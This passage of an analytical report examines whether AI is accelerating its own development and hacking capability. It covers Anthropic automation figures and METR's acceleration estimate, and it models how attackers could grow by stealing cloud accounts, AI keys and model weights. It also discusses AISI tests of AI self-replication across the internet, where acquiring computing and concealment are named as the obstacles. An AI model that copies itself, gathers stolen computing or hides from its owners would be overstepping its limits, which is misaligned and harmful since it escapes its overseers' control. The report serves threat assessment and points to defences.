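Even a true acceleration might not improve every part of hacking. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to appear first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Writing exploits is one of these tasks, but staying hidden for months and judging stolen documents are not. A burst of progress in AI research could therefore make attackers much better at finding ways in without making them much better at staying hidden.

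### What happened inside Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. Its automation index runs from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works without people. At level 4, which Anthropic calls AI "leading", the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of the company's AI research and development at that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

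The index measures who does the work, not how fast the results improve. A company could automate all of its easy tasks and progress no faster if the difficult ones still take as long. Anthropic ran into this problem as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the slowest step. The company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

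Human attention was still scarce later in the year. Anthropic's agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Doubling the agents' speed would therefore shorten a session by only about a tenth. The company can run many agents at once because waiting agents cost little, but each one adds work for the people who direct them.

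Some evidence suggests that people could delegate more of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how well AI and human researchers choose what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models.

In its stock market filing, Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps develop the next, which keeps accelerating the company's progress. It reports that the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. By the third quarter, each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has a reason to emphasise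 this loop, although it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

METR tested the effect on the pace of progress more directly, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and seeing confidential data on training, computing and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). About 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, and growth in computing didn't explain it, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

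This is the best evidence so far that the loop has a substantial effect, and it is newer than the data behind the 9% estimate. It also shows that a large increase in work can produce a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. If the whole increase in pace had come from the 250-fold increase in Claude use, each tenfold increase in use would have made progress only about 30% faster. This comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

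METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. Anthropic could censor confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that the estimate could be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up development further.

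Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it doesn't show whether *m* exceeds *b*, because METR compared average speeds in two periods. A single jump to a new steady pace could produce the same figure as a pace that was still rising. Anthropic also kept adding people and computing power. A better test would track the pace over several generations of models and subtract the effect of the added resources.

AISI had underestimated progress all year. When it published the Zero Energy tests in December, it said there was currently "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as quoted by The Jakarta Post. But AISI measures what models can do, not why they improved, so its results are consistent with both a self-sustaining loop and rapid growth in spending.

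In January, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned that there was not enough evidence to forecast automated AI research, and that an extreme acceleration might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's study has since improved the evidence for one company. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it has not reached full self-improvement, which is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

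### Growth through stolen computing

All of this research takes place in companies that pay for their chips. A hacking system might instead grow by stealing computing power, using it to hack better, and then stealing more. Groups using ARTEX already do something like the first part when they steal keys for AI services and use them to look for other keys.

Suppose each stolen account leads to *g* new ones a day and owners close a share *d* of the stolen accounts each day. The number of stolen accounts grows only if *g* is greater than *d*. If an account leads to one new account every five days and lasts four days on average, it produces 0.8 new accounts before it is closed, and the operation dies out. If it lasts ten days, it produces two, and the operation grows. Better hacking raises *g* and better concealment lowers *d*, so ability helps a thief gather resources. Owners can reverse the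 growth by noticing unusual use sooner, which raises *d*.

The growth also ends when the attacker runs short of accounts to steal. If *K* accounts have weak enough protection and owners keep making the same mistakes, the number in the attacker's hands settles at about

*K* × (1 − *d*/*g*)

or half of them in the second example. If owners correct their mistakes, *K* itself shrinks. Someone who steals more also becomes easier to notice, because the real customers receive the bills.

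More computing wouldn't necessarily make the attacker's progress accelerate, even before the supply ran out. On AISI's earlier ranges, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. At that rate, an attacker whose stolen computing grew tenfold every three months would gain about the same number of steps every three months.

To do better than that, the attacker would have to train a better model, and training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Accounts scattered across other people's systems are a poor substitute because the connections between them are slow and an owner may shut an account down at any moment. A stolen key for an AI service normally lets the thief use a model but not alter it.

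Stolen computing worth $100,000 a month could also support a lot of crime but not much frontier research. It would pay for almost 600 attacks a month at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs, but would take 26 months to match the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on just the reinforcement learning for one model. A criminal group could instead buy computing with its ransom income, and a government can pay for its own.

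Tests of self-replication raise the more worrying possibility that an AI system could do this for itself. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on AISI's tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting new computing and keeping access to it. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The models of late 2026 are much better at breaking into networks, so they probably have less trouble getting computing. Keeping access depends more on concealment, at which they seem to have improved less.

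### Stolen models

Stealing a model's weights would help an attacker more suddenly. The thief would get the results of an expensive training run without paying for it, with as few controls as an open-weight model has. The stolen model might then help the thief steal a better one.

But this loop can only help the thief catch up with the laboratories. A thief who succeeds every time has at most the best model that somebody else has built, and gets the next one only after its developer has trained it. To get ahead, the thief would have to do original research, which requires experiments and computing power. Stolen training methods could make that research cheaper, but the thief would still need chips to do it.

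The advantage also fades quickly. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within about that time. The thief could still do great damage in those months, particularly if the laboratory had withheld the model because of its hacking ability. A laboratory can make the theft harder by limiting who can access the weights and, because a large model's files are enormous, how fast data can leave its network.
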